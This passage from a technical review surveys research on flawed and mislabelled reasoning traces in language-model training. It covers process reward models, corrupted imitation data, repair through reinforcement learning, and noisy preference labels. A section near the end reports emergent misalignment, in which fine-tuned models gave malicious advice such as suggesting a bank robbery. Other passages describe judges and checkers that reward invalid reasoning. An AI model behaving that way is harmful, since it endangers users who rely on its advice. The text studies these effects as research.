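| Monte Carlo, Xie and colleagues | 30.4 |
| The same, after checking for self-correction | 44.3 |
| The same, after also revising labels in training | 57.4 |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo with SCAN | 59.1 |
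| Monte Carlo combined with a large critic model | 73.5 |

Xie and colleagues provide the clearer evidence that noise was the problem, because they trained all three of their models on the same pool of traces. Ding and colleagues report a gain of 39.2 points, from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the score of the untrained Qwen model acting as a judge, so any training would have produced much of the gain. They also ran a more controlled test, in which a second model filtered the Monte Carlo labels. With 100,000 training examples, F1 was 52.5 without SCAN and 60.8 with it.

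SCAN's lead over human labels comes from easier problems. On GSM8K, the SCAN model scores 80.9, compared with 68.2 for the model trained on PRM800K's human labels. On OlympiadBench problems, it scores 45.9, compared with 50.7 for the human-label model. It finds more of the errors in these harder problems (44.2% against 35.7%) but approves only 47.8% of the sound traces, compared with 87.3%. A reward model that rejects about half of the sound solutions to hard problems could train a solver to avoid the reasoning those problems need.

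### Choosing solutions and locating errors

The differences are far smaller when reward models only have to choose a solution. Ding and colleagues had each reward model pick one of eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Averaged over four tests, accuracy was 68.3% with Math-Shepherd labels, 69.3% with human labels and 70.1% with SCAN. The model trained with a large critic also scored 70.1%, although its F1 for locating errors was 14 points higher than SCAN's. Ding and colleagues explain that Monte Carlo labels depend on how a solution turns out, which is a good guide to its overall quality but a poor one to the exact position of an error.

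Choosing among answers is also a weak test of a reward model, because a majority vote already does it well. The vote scored 68.7% in the same experiment. In tests by Xie and colleagues with a 14-billion-parameter solver, their final reward model averaged 75.9% and the majority vote 75.8%. The reward model trained on raw Monte Carlo step labels, which are noisy, scored 71.5%, worse than using no reward model and taking the solver's single greedy answer, which scored 72.7%.

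Reward models also detect some kinds of error more easily than others. Ding and colleagues sorted 60 errors into three types, and the SCAN model caught 15 of 20 calculation errors, 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual errors. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that the model would catch the false product in the slip trace more readily than the irrelevant subtraction in the lucky one. SCAN's training data adds to this weakness because every step of a trace that reaches the right answer is labeled as sound.

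### Low-scoring steps with positive labels

A hard label marks a step as correct whether one or all 16 of its completions succeed. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, argue that many of the steps labeled correct with few successful completions are actually errors. They studied reward models for problems that combine text and images, using a public collection of 565,000 traces with 16 completions per step. Only 3.57% of the steps in this collection are labeled incorrect.

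They model the noise as a chance $\eta$ that a label is flipped. If $q$ is the true probability that a step is correct, and $\phi$ the model's internal representation of it, the average squared size of the training gradient for an ideal model is

$$\big[(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q) + \eta\big]\,\|\phi\|^2 .$$

Without noise, this is largest for uncertain steps ($q$ near 0.5) and close to zero for obvious ones. As $\eta$ rises, the part that depends on the step shrinks, and it vanishes at $\eta = 0.25$. Label errors alone then make an obvious step change the model as much as an uncertain one. The formula assumes that both kinds of label flip equally often, which isn't true of Monte Carlo labels, so it is more useful for explaining the problem than for measuring it.

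Requiring more successes before labelling a step sound made the results worse. With InternVL2.5-8B, the F1 score on a human-labelled test was 65.1 when one success was enough, 64.3 when the threshold was two and 63.0 when it was three. Using the raw scores as soft labels gave 61.5. In the earlier example with 16 completions, raising the threshold from one success to three cuts the chance that the flawed step with a 10% rescue rate gets a positive label from 81% to 21%. But it also raises the chance that the sound step with a 20% success rate gets a negative label from 3% to 35%. Since most steps in the collection are probably sound, the higher threshold probably adds more wrong labels than it removes, which would explain the lower scores.

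Li and colleagues instead keep the labels and select whole traces. Their score for a trace is

$$\text{BIS} = \big(p(1-p) + \alpha\big)\,R,$$

where $p$ is the share of steps with a positive label, $R$ is the average Monte Carlo score of those steps, and $\alpha = 0.05$. A trace with three positive steps out of five has $p(1-p) = 0.24$. If its positive steps average 0.8, it scores 0.23, but if they average 0.1, it scores only 0.03. A trace with no errors at all scores at most 0.05. The formula thus favours traces that begin with clearly sound steps and then go wrong.

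InternVL2.5-8B reached an F1 of 65.5 when trained on the best 10% of traces by this score, compared with 65.1 on the full collection and 62.9 on a random 10%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed 25% of the traces to match the full collection. Selecting the traces with the lowest average Monte Carlo scores gathered the most doubtful positives, but it still beat random selection because it raised the share of negative steps from 3.6% to 12.6%.

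### Judges that explain their verdicts

Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge to do this for single steps, using reinforcement learning that rewards verdicts matching Monte Carlo labels. The judge can therefore also earn a reward for arguing that a step is sound when it contains an error that later steps correct.

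Judges that write out their reasoning can produce lucky traces too, reaching the right verdict through a bad argument. A judge might prefer the clean bakery solution to the one with the slip because the clean one is shorter. Rewarding only the verdict reinforces the bad argument as well. Lucky verdicts should be more common than lucky answers to mathematics problems, because a guess between two responses has a 50% chance of being right. If a judge has a good reason for its verdict in 60% of cases and guesses in the rest, it is right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its right verdicts are guesses.

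Two methods train a judge model on its reasoning as well as its verdict. In *R-Align* (2026), a second model checks the judge's analysis against a reference, and the judge earns a reward of 1 only if the verdict is correct and the analysis passes. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for the verdict by a score for the judge's reasons. The judge lists its reasons in order, and the score is the list's average precision, which is higher when reasons that people also gave appear near the top. For example, if people gave two reasons and the judge lists them first and third, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If it lists them third and fourth, the score is (1/3 + 2/4)/2 = 0.42.

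Both methods can penalise a valid argument that the reference lacks. For instance, a judge could reject the slip trace because 44 isn't divisible by 12, while the reference recalculates 4 × 12. *Judging the Justification* (2026) avoids this by asking whether the argument gives valid, well-supported reasons, whatever the reference contains. It then trains the judge on preference pairs in which a correct verdict is always preferred to a wrong one, and the better-argued of two correct verdicts is preferred. A well-argued wrong verdict is never the preferred example. The paper reports better results than strong generative judges, but the method still needs some way to tell good arguments from bad ones, which is what the judge was supposed to learn.

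### Training on solutions and on checks of solutions

The same model can also learn to solve problems and to check answers. Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, compared the two kinds of training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using traces the model wrote for 2,000 GSM8K problems. One version trained with DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions. The other trained on pairs of checks, in which the model accepts or rejects a proposed answer, and the check with the correct verdict is the chosen response.

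At test time, each model answered a problem and then checked its own answer. The acknowledgement rate is the share of a model's wrong answers that it rejected. The counts below follow from the published percentages and the sample sizes, which were 350 problems for the first two models and 250 for the third.

| | Untrained | Trained on solutions | Trained on checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
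| Wrong answers rejected (acknowledgement rate) | 67.8% (40 of 59) | 44.7% (21 of 47) | 46.3% (19 of 41) |
| Right answers rejected | 13.4% (39 of 291) | 10.2% (31 of 303) | 4.3% (9 of 209) |
| Share of rejected answers that were wrong | 51% | 40% | 68% |

Training on solutions improved accuracy, while training on checks hardly changed it. Both made the model less likely to identify its wrong answers as wrong. Nikazad and Ramanujan attribute this to preference training making the model more confident. The model trained on solutions also made fewer mistakes, so another possible explanation in its case is that the remaining ones were harder to detect.

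That explanation doesn't fit the model trained on checks, whose answer accuracy barely changed. After training, it rejected fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones, and its overall rejection rate fell from 23% to 11%. The share of correct verdicts rose from 83% to 88%, and a rejection was more likely to indicate a real mistake. But most of the model's answers were right, so accepting every answer would have been correct 84% of the time. Verdict accuracy can therefore improve while a model misses more of its own errors. Where missed errors are harmful, the training checks may need a larger share of wrong answers, or the loss may need to penalise accepting a wrong answer more heavily.

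## How the share of flawed traces affects later reasoning

A verifier needs wrong traces to learn from, but a solver that imitates them can learn to repeat their errors. The harm depends on how many flawed traces there are and on what is wrong with them. When Chandra and colleagues added more traces full of invented formulas to the training data, accuracy fell steadily, yet ordinary wrong traces did much less damage. The bakery problem, with 4 trays of 12 rolls and 30 rolls sold, can illustrate four types of error that researchers have studied:

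| Type of error | Steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Local slip | 4 × 12 = 44 rolls baked. 48 − 30 = 18. | 18 |
| Carried error | 4 × 12 = 44 rolls baked. 44 − 30 = 14. | 14 |
| Wrong answer attached | 4 × 12 = 48 rolls baked. 48 − 30 = 18. | 14 |
| Corrected mistake | 4 × 12 = 44 rolls baked. No, 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 30 = 18. | 18 |

Filtering on final answers would keep the traces with the local slip and the corrected mistake but discard the other two, including the only trace whose steps are all valid.

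Training traces can contain a surprising number of local errors without much harm to a model's later reasoning. In one small model, later reinforcement learning also restored nearly all the answer accuracy lost to corrupted traces. It is less clear whether such training repairs the reasoning itself.

### Local slips and carried errors

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, compared local and carried errors. Their program works through a calculation, such as adding two numbers digit by digit, and prints the intermediate values as a reasoning trace. They created local errors by changing random digits after the program had finished, and carried errors by changing numbers while it was running, so that later lines used the wrong values. They then fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small language model, on 20,000 traces.

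Even when every training trace had about 70% of its digits changed, the model learned to add numbers of up to ten digits perfectly. It failed only when the rate reached 90%. A simple calculation helps explain this. Suppose a program replaces a share $c$ of the digits with random digits from 0 to 9. At any position, the correct digit then appears with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-c) + \frac{c}{10},$$

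and each wrong digit appears with probability $c/10$. At $c = 0.7$, these probabilities are 0.37 and 0.07, so the correct digit is still about five times as common as any other, and greedy decoding can still get it right. At $c = 1$, all ten digits are equally common, and there is nothing left to learn.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on answers without steps lost accuracy steadily as the share of noisy examples rose. Havrilla and Iyer suggest two further reasons. A model needs few examples to learn a method from its steps, and it can use several earlier steps at once, so a single false number need not cause an error. The numbers in the question also stayed clean.

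Carried errors did more damage than local errors. At rates above 50%, the model failed on every task. In finding the median of a list, which can require halving a number, it could not learn to halve reliably at rates above 30%. If each new number has a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that ten in a row are all correct is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. With local errors at the same rate, about 70% of the digits are still correct at that point in the trace. Carried errors also made some traces much longer, which probably added to the difficulty.

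Havrilla and Iyer also deleted lines at random from every trace. Accuracy on addition fell to about 60% when they deleted three quarters of the lines, but was 91% when they deleted all of them and the model only had to give the answer.

### Wrong numbers and disordered steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on a much larger model and on ordinary mathematical reasoning. They collected 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model whose long traces often change direction or check earlier work. They damaged these traces in several ways and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. They also trained it on an equal number of QwQ traces that ended in wrong answers.

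The table gives average percentage accuracy over four mathematics tests. The published average for the untrained model is 56.7, but the model's four scores average 54.2.

| Training traces | Share changed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.2 |
| Correct | – | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | – | 63.1 |
| Digits replaced at random | 20%, 50%, 70%, 100% | 64.5, 64.2, 62.0, 2.7 |
| Sentences with "wait" and similar words removed | 20%, 50%, 100% | 62.3, 65.9, 63.0 |
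| Steps shuffled | 33%, 67%, 100% | 62.3, 57.2, 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 33%, 67%, 100% | 62.3, 53.5, 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with steps from other traces | 33%, 67%, 100% | 63.7, 52.0, 44.5 |

The results for random digits resemble those for the tiny Pythia model. Accuracy hardly changed until 70% of the digits were random, then collapsed when all of them were, as the probability calculation would predict.

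Training on traces with wrong answers instead of correct ones lowered the average score by 3.2 points, about a quarter of the gain from correct traces. Most of that gap comes from AIME 2024, where the model trained on correct traces solved 12 of 30 problems and the model trained on wrong ones solved 9. On the other three tests, the gap averages one point. Unlike random digits, errors in real wrong traces usually carry into later steps, so such errors seem less harmful when each trace contains only a few and the rest of the reasoning is coherent.

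Disordered reasoning did the most harm. When Li and colleagues replaced every step with one from another trace that had a correct answer but was unrelated to the surrounding steps, the trained model scored almost ten points below the untrained one. It learned to write about a "Case 2" without having given a Case 1. After training on shuffled steps, the model began more than 92% of its responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Setlur and colleagues had seen similar harm after inserting misleading steps into correct traces.

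All three tests of structure left the worked solution at the end of each trace intact. But a model trained on these solutions alone scored about five points below the untrained model. Models therefore seem to learn something from the exploration before the solution, including its dead ends and checks, that they do not learn from the solution itself.

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters for learning to reason and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The second claim is too strong. Errors from random digits largely cancel out, and the experiment did not test the same mistake repeated throughout the data. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also solved 84.8% of MATH-500 problems before this training, so it had little arithmetic left to learn. A weaker model could depend much more on the numbers in its training traces.

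### Mistakes followed by corrections

Training on corrected mistakes can teach a model to recover from errors, which error-free traces cannot. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this by training models from scratch on synthetic word problems in which some quantities depend on others. The typical mistake is to start calculating a quantity before the ones it depends on are known. In the bakery problem, a solution might start calculating the number of rolls remaining before working out how many the baker made. The researchers inserted such false starts at random, followed each with a marker that cancels it, and then continued with a correct step.

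On one set of problems requiring 23 operations, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free training data to 94% when each step in the data had a 50% chance of starting with a mistake that was then corrected. The training problems required at most 15 operations. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so the one trained with corrected mistakes saw fewer problems.

The trained model rarely made mistakes like those in its training data, because they were spread over many possibilities. If a step has two valid choices and eight invalid ones, and half the training examples start with a mistake, each valid choice has a probability of 0.25 and each invalid one about 0.06. With mistakes at 20% of steps, the trained model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem. Excluding the mistaken text from the loss made little difference. At the 50% rate, average accuracy over all the tests was 97.5% with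 that text included in the loss and 97.7% with it excluded, compared with 91.8% for error-free data.

Mistakes like these are hard to produce for real problems, so Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler substitute. They took a quantity from later in the correct solution, inserted it too early and then cancelled it. This requires no understanding of the problem, but some of the "mistakes" are steps that would have been valid at that point. Average accuracy rose to 95.5% at an insertion rate of 10%, but fell to 74.6% at 50%. The drop may occur because only one or two later quantities remain near the end of a solution, so the false start can become as likely as the correct step.

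Models trained on error-free data did not easily learn to correct mistakes afterwards. Ye and colleagues tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. With mistakes at 20% of steps, average scores ranged from 85.2% to 92.9%, at best one point above the error-free model. Training all the weights on as much text as in the original training raised the average to 96.9%. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend including corrected mistakes in the initial training.

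Their setting makes correction unusually easy. The marker cancels a mistake as soon as the solution names the wrong quantity, before any false number enters the calculation. In an ordinary trace, many lines may build on an error before the model flags it.

*Contextual Drag* (2026) fine-tunes GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, to check a draft solution and start again if the draft is wrong. This training made the model more robust to wrong drafts but lowered its accuracy on competition mathematics when it had to check a draft before answering. The paper suggests that a model trained to start over may make less use of the correct parts of a draft.

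### Whether later training repairs the damage

In *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, Cho (2024) measured how accuracy falls as false reasoning takes up more of the training data, and tested whether clean data can restore it. The data came from about 20,000 questions on science, common sense, reasoning and programming. For most of them, ChatGPT wrote one explanation supporting the correct answer and one supporting a randomly chosen wrong answer. Cho fine-tuned two 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models, now several generations old, on different mixtures of these explanations and tested them on 16 benchmarks.

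| Share of false traces | LLaMA 1, average | LLaMA 2, average | LLaMA 2, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.7 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| 25% | 52.8 | 55.8 | 54.4 |
| 50% | 52.1 | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| 75% | 50.1 | 51.1 | 49.3 |
| 100% | 48.0 | 45.7 | 19.7 |

For LLaMA 2, replacing the last quarter of correct traces did almost as much harm as replacing the first three quarters. With all of them replaced, the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among MMLU's four options. A model that had only lost its knowledge would score near 25%, so this one had apparently learned to avoid answers it could still recognise as correct. For example, it chose the Sun when asked which planet humans live on. This did not happen when a minority of the traces were still correct.

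Cho then retrained the fully corrupted LLaMA 2 on the correct traces. Most of its scores recovered substantially, but it did not match a model trained only on correct traces.

Reinforcement learning seems to do better, at least in the experiments by Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They used OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, and the GSM8K word problems. To make their corruptions realistic, they examined 601 wrong traces from a preliminary training run and identified six types of error, which covered 93.5% of those traces. Applied to the first step of the bakery problem, the errors would look like this:

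| Error | Corrupted step |
|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 4 × 12 = 44 |
| Invented number | 4 × 17 = 68 |
| Wrong operation | 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33 |
| Wrong number from the problem | 4 × 30 = 120 |
| Extra step | 4 × 12 × 30 = 1,440 |
| Missing step | 4 = 4 |

Misra and colleagues used a program to put one of these six errors into a correct GSM8K trace and recalculate the later steps that depended on it. They varied the type of error, its position (first or last equation), and the share of corrupted traces (ten levels, from 10% to 100%). They also used three combinations of trace and answer: a wrong trace with a wrong answer, a wrong trace with the right answer, and a correct trace with a wrong answer. These choices give 6 × 2 × 10 × 3 = 360 training sets, plus one uncorrupted set.

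They trained a copy of the model to imitate each set, then trained every copy with GRPO on the original GSM8K problems, using the correct answer key. After imitation alone, the average pass@2 score fell from 43.61% with no corrupted traces to 13.80% when all the traces were corrupted. After GRPO, the average was about 60% at every level of corruption and never more than half a percentage point below the score for uncorrupted traces.

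Individual training sets show an even larger recovery. After imitating the worst set, the model scored 0.04%, yet after GRPO no model scored more than 1.83 points below the one that had started from uncorrupted traces. This is surprising because GRPO needs at least one correct attempt in a group, and at 0.04% only about one in 600 groups of eight would include a correct attempt. Apparently, even such rare successes could start the recovery over 40,000 training steps.

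The type of corruption mattered mainly before reinforcement learning. An error in the first equation did more damage than one in the last, presumably because it spoiled more of the trace. Correct traces with wrong answers did the most damage, even more than traces in which both were wrong. This may be because the scoring program checks only the final answer. A model that learns to write 48 − 30 = 18 and then answer 14 fails even when its reasoning is right. If the training traces are wrong but their answers follow from the reasoning, a model that still reasons correctly can also answer correctly. Wrong traces with right answers did the least damage.

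### Eight wrong sums

Misra and colleagues also replaced the GSM8K traces with short addition examples that contain almost no reasoning. Each has a question about the sum of two random numbers, a one-line result, and the same result repeated as the answer. In the incorrect version, the result is another random number, as in 655 + 115 = 26. The researchers call these form-only traces because a model can learn little from them besides the layout of a response.

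| Imitation stage before GRPO | Score after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00 |
| Correct GSM8K traces | 60.71 |
| Eight correct sums | 60.93 |
| Eight incorrect sums | 69.30 |
| Best set of correct sums | 69.82 |

A model trained to imitate eight wrong sums ended up scoring almost nine points higher than one trained to imitate thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that models learn form from imitation and develop the reasoning through reinforcement learning alone.

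The gain from imitation probably overstates how much reasoning ability the model lacked without it. The scoring program accepts answers only in an exact format, and the model trained without imitation wrote badly formatted traces. With 32 attempts per problem instead of two, it solved 80.1% of the problems, less than ten points behind the other models. It could evidently solve most of the problems but often failed to give its answer in the required format.

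The form-only sets' advantage over correct GSM8K traces could come from their simpler text, from much less imitation training (they contained at most 256 examples), or from both. Misra and colleagues suggest that long training on detailed solutions limits what a model later explores. If so, short training on a few good GSM8K solutions might work just as well. Eight wrong sums also beat eight correct ones by more than eight points, which is hard to explain. Some of that gap is probably chance variation between runs.

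Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy after imitation and accuracy after GRPO, partly because the GSM8K-trained models had such similar final scores. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning might still spend less effort on filtering traces, as they propose. But their evidence comes from one small model on one set of easy problems, with a correct answer key for every problem in the GRPO stage. Harder problems would yield fewer early successes, and with a faulty answer key, GRPO could reinforce the errors it removed here.

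The test scores and GRPO's reward also depend only on final answers, so accuracy could recover fully while some of the flawed reasoning remains.

### Flawed steps behind right answers

A model's answers to medical questions can improve while its reasoning gets worse. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on explanations that a much stronger DeepSeek model had written for medical exam questions. The training improved the usual measures. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 sampled answers rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, and Qwen3-8B's confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

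The researchers then used another language model, Kimi-K2.6, to check each step of the explanations separately for factual errors, regardless of tone or fluency. Among steps not marked as uncertain, the share that were flawed rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. On the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training, it rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A developer who uses the student's explanations to train another model therefore would not remove the problem by discarding those with wrong answers.

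Copying the teacher's errors can't fully account for the increase, because only 17.3% of the steps in the teacher's explanations were flawed, far fewer than in the student's explanations before training. Jiang and colleagues argue that the student learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to support each claim. The largest increase was in steps that proposed or weighed possible diagnoses, where the error rate rose from 31.1% to 61.8%.

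Accuracy could still improve because each question has only a few possible answers. After training, the majority vote was right on 159 questions it had gotten wrong before, and wrong on 40 it had gotten right. In 123 of the 159, the right option had been the student's second most common answer before training, so a modest shift in votes was enough. An explanation, by contrast, contains many factual claims that the answer key does not cover.

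Flawed steps also increased in larger students and in one from another model family, but not in every case. The accuracy measure differs between some rows, so the table is useful for comparing before-and-after figures within a row. All figures are percentages.

| Student | Accuracy, before and after | Flawed steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 → 84.4 | 30.6 → 50.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, weaker teacher | 74.7 → 78.8 | 30.6 → 41.1 |
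| Qwen3-14B | 78.9 → 86.8 | 31.5 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6 → 67.6 | 56.5 → 49.1 |

Mistral-7B started with much less medical knowledge, and training improved both its answers and its reasoning. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the share of flawed steps barely changed. On GSM8K, it rose from 6.7% before training to 11.3% after, a much smaller increase than in medicine. Mathematical steps constrain the final answer more tightly, so the results for medicine may not apply to the mathematics experiments above.

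The exact percentages vary by judge, but every judge found an increase. With other judges and instructions, the increase ranged from 7.7 to 19.8 points. When the main judge couldn't see the answer key, the rate still rose from 28.8% to 46.2%. A clinical expert checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them, and found errors in 27.4% of the original student's steps, 40.7% of the trained student's and 2.4% of the teacher's.

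### Wider misbehaviour

Imitating wrong answers can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately incorrect responses in several subjects, including mathematics, health and car maintenance. The models then gave malicious or illegal advice on unrelated questions, and one trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. With health advice, the effect appeared when 25% of the training responses were wrong, and an internal feature linked to it became more active at 5%. In a model trained on insecure code, training on 120 correct examples almost eliminated the effect. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an earlier finding that invalid solutions to mathematics problems also make a model more prone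 to malicious behaviour. Other recent work finds narrower effects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saw consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and it emerged late in training, so stopping earlier could often prevent it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it was weaker on prompts that differed more from the training data. Fine-tuning on ordinary mathematical reasoning can also reduce safety, according to *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), so a fair test would need a comparison model trained on correct traces. Wang and colleagues also used responses that a model had written to be wrong on purpose, whereas most wrong traces are failed attempts to answer correctly. Their results are a good reason to check for wider misbehaviour after imitation training, but only weak evidence that ordinary wrong traces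 cause it.

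## What happens when traces are marked wrongly

In the last section, reinforcement learning repaired the corrupted models using a correct answer key, which developers don't always have. A wrong trace can still be useful if it is marked wrong, but a mislabelled trace pushes the model in the wrong direction. If the key to the bakery problem misprinted 18 as 14, for example, the slip trace would be marked correct and training would reinforce the slip.

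The harm depends more on which marks are wrong than on how many. Random errors partly cancel out, as they did in imitation training, but a model can learn errors that follow a pattern, so those don't cancel out.

### How labels fail

Labels fail in several ways, which the bakery problem can illustrate:

| Cause | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | The trace ends with "eighteen" and the key has 18 | A right trace counts as wrong |
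| Faulty answer key | The key has 14 | The clean trace counts as wrong and the slip trace as right |
| Weak test | A program that always prints 18 passes the only test | A wrong program counts as right |
| Invalid steps | The lucky trace reaches 18 | A flawed trace counts as right |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, but the checkers also reject 7% to 14% of right answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct. Common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten but equivalent answers, depending on which of four configurations was used. Such errors probably account for many of the traces that Tian and colleagues filed under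 "Evaluation System", and for some of those that REDI's two-checker rule marked wrong.

Language models used as judges err more often by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Software tests also tend to accept incorrect programs. The original MBPP tests accept 15.3% of the base-model programs that a larger set of tests rejects, though only about half of those programs were wrong on inspection. Step labels estimated by sampling err in both directions, as explained in the section on reward models.

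### Right answers with invalid traces

Even a perfect answer check gives little information about the steps. In September 2026, Puduppully and colleagues measured this using the synthetic word problems and step-checking program from the first section. They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested it on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty.

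| Operations | Correct answers | With an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

Of the 750 invalid traces on the hardest problems, 352 were too garbled for the program to read, and 14 misused names or the order of steps. The other 384 had correct form and arithmetic, so a checker that only recalculated the sums would have passed them. They failed only when the program compared them with the problem, and nearly all of them used the wrong quantities in some step.

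The 31.6% figure may not carry over to ordinary mathematics. All answers in these problems are whole numbers from 0 to 22, and always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time, so it is easy to get the right answer by luck. The check is also strict, rejecting a step that reads the wrong quantity even if that quantity happens to have the right value. The trend is more informative than the exact share. As problems became harder than those in training, a right answer became weaker evidence of sound steps. Rejection sampling on hard problems, where correct traces are scarce, could therefore collect a larger share of flawed traces.

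Such traces do not necessarily lower answer accuracy. Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on traces after scrambling about the first tenth of the sentences into a meaningless block of tokens. The model never wrote a valid trace, but it solved 60.1% of the hardest problems, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces. Scrambling 30% of the sentences did more damage, but the model still solved 74.9% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 24.7% for a model trained on answers alone. However, Gupta and Joshi point out that if the reward is supposed to represent valid reasoning, every right answer with invalid steps is a false positive.

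### What flipped pairs do to a preference loss

For preference pairs, the effect of random errors has an exact answer. Suppose each pair contains a right trace and a wrong one, and random errors swap the labels in a share $e$ of the pairs. Let $m$ be the margin in favour of the trace that is really right. For a reward model this is the difference between the two scores, and for DPO it is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios. The average loss is

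$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m).$$

Its derivative is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm} = -(1-e)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) + e\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(m) - (1-e),$$

which is zero when $\sigma(m) = 1-e$. The best margin is therefore

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

| Share of labels flipped | Best margin | Probability given to the right trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No limit | 1 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.90 |
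| 25% | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

When 10% of labels are flipped, nine correct labels each push the margin up with a weight of 0.1 for every flipped label that pulls it down with a weight of 0.9, so the two effects cancel out. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for reward models and DPO in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*.

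As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, the margin between the right trace and the wrong one stays positive, so in theory the model still ranks every pair correctly. In DPO, even the reduced margin can be more than enough. At the optimum, DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of the right trace against the wrong one by $((1-e)/e)^{1/\beta}$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels flipped. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a quarter of the labels flipped, that factor is $3^{10}$, or 59,049.

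In chat data, people may disagree about which response is better even when no labels are wrong. *ROPO* (2024) covers this case. If a share $P$ of clean labels favours a response, randomly flipping each label with probability $e$ moves the learned preference to $P + (1-2P)e$. With $P = 0.8$ and $e = 0.25$, the preference falls to 0.65 and the margin, measured in log-odds, falls from 1.39 to 0.62.

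These formulas describe averages over unlimited data. A real training set usually contains each pair once, with one label, and a large model can memorise the flipped labels. The ordinary loss makes this more likely because it gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks against their labels, which often include the mislabelled ones.

### Random and systematic flips

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on general chat data with up to half the labels flipped at random. The results mostly match the derivation. Compared with training on clean labels, the margin halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for an 86-million-parameter model, and when 32.6% were flipped for a 2-billion-parameter model. Accuracy hardly changed at first. For the smaller model, flipping 10% of labels lowered it by only 0.9 points, and it reached chance only at 50%. A developer who checks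 only accuracy could easily miss the shrinking margin.

Wu then had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 responses and scored their choices with the clean reward model. With half the labels flipped, the choices were no better than random, although the flawed model's own scores kept rising as the number of responses grew. Its scores also correlated more strongly with response length. An ordinary reward model in *PaTaRM* (2025) also fell to chance at 50% flips, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports 53.2% accuracy after training on entirely random labels, down from 84.3% with clean ones.

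Systematic errors behave differently because the derivation applies separately to any group of pairs that the model can tell apart. Suppose 10% of the pairs contain a right answer written in words, and the checker rejects every one of them. Flipping 10% of labels at random would leave a margin of 2.20 everywhere. Here, every label in this group is flipped and none of the others are, so the loss pushes the group's margin in the wrong direction without limit. The model learns that answers in words are bad, and the correct labels elsewhere do little to offset this.

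*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares the two kinds of error by training Pythia-2.8B on general chat data with flips that were either random or dependent on response length. The table shows the percentage of pairs the trained model ranked correctly. Dr.DPO is an earlier loss designed to resist noise.

| Flips | Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | DPO | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
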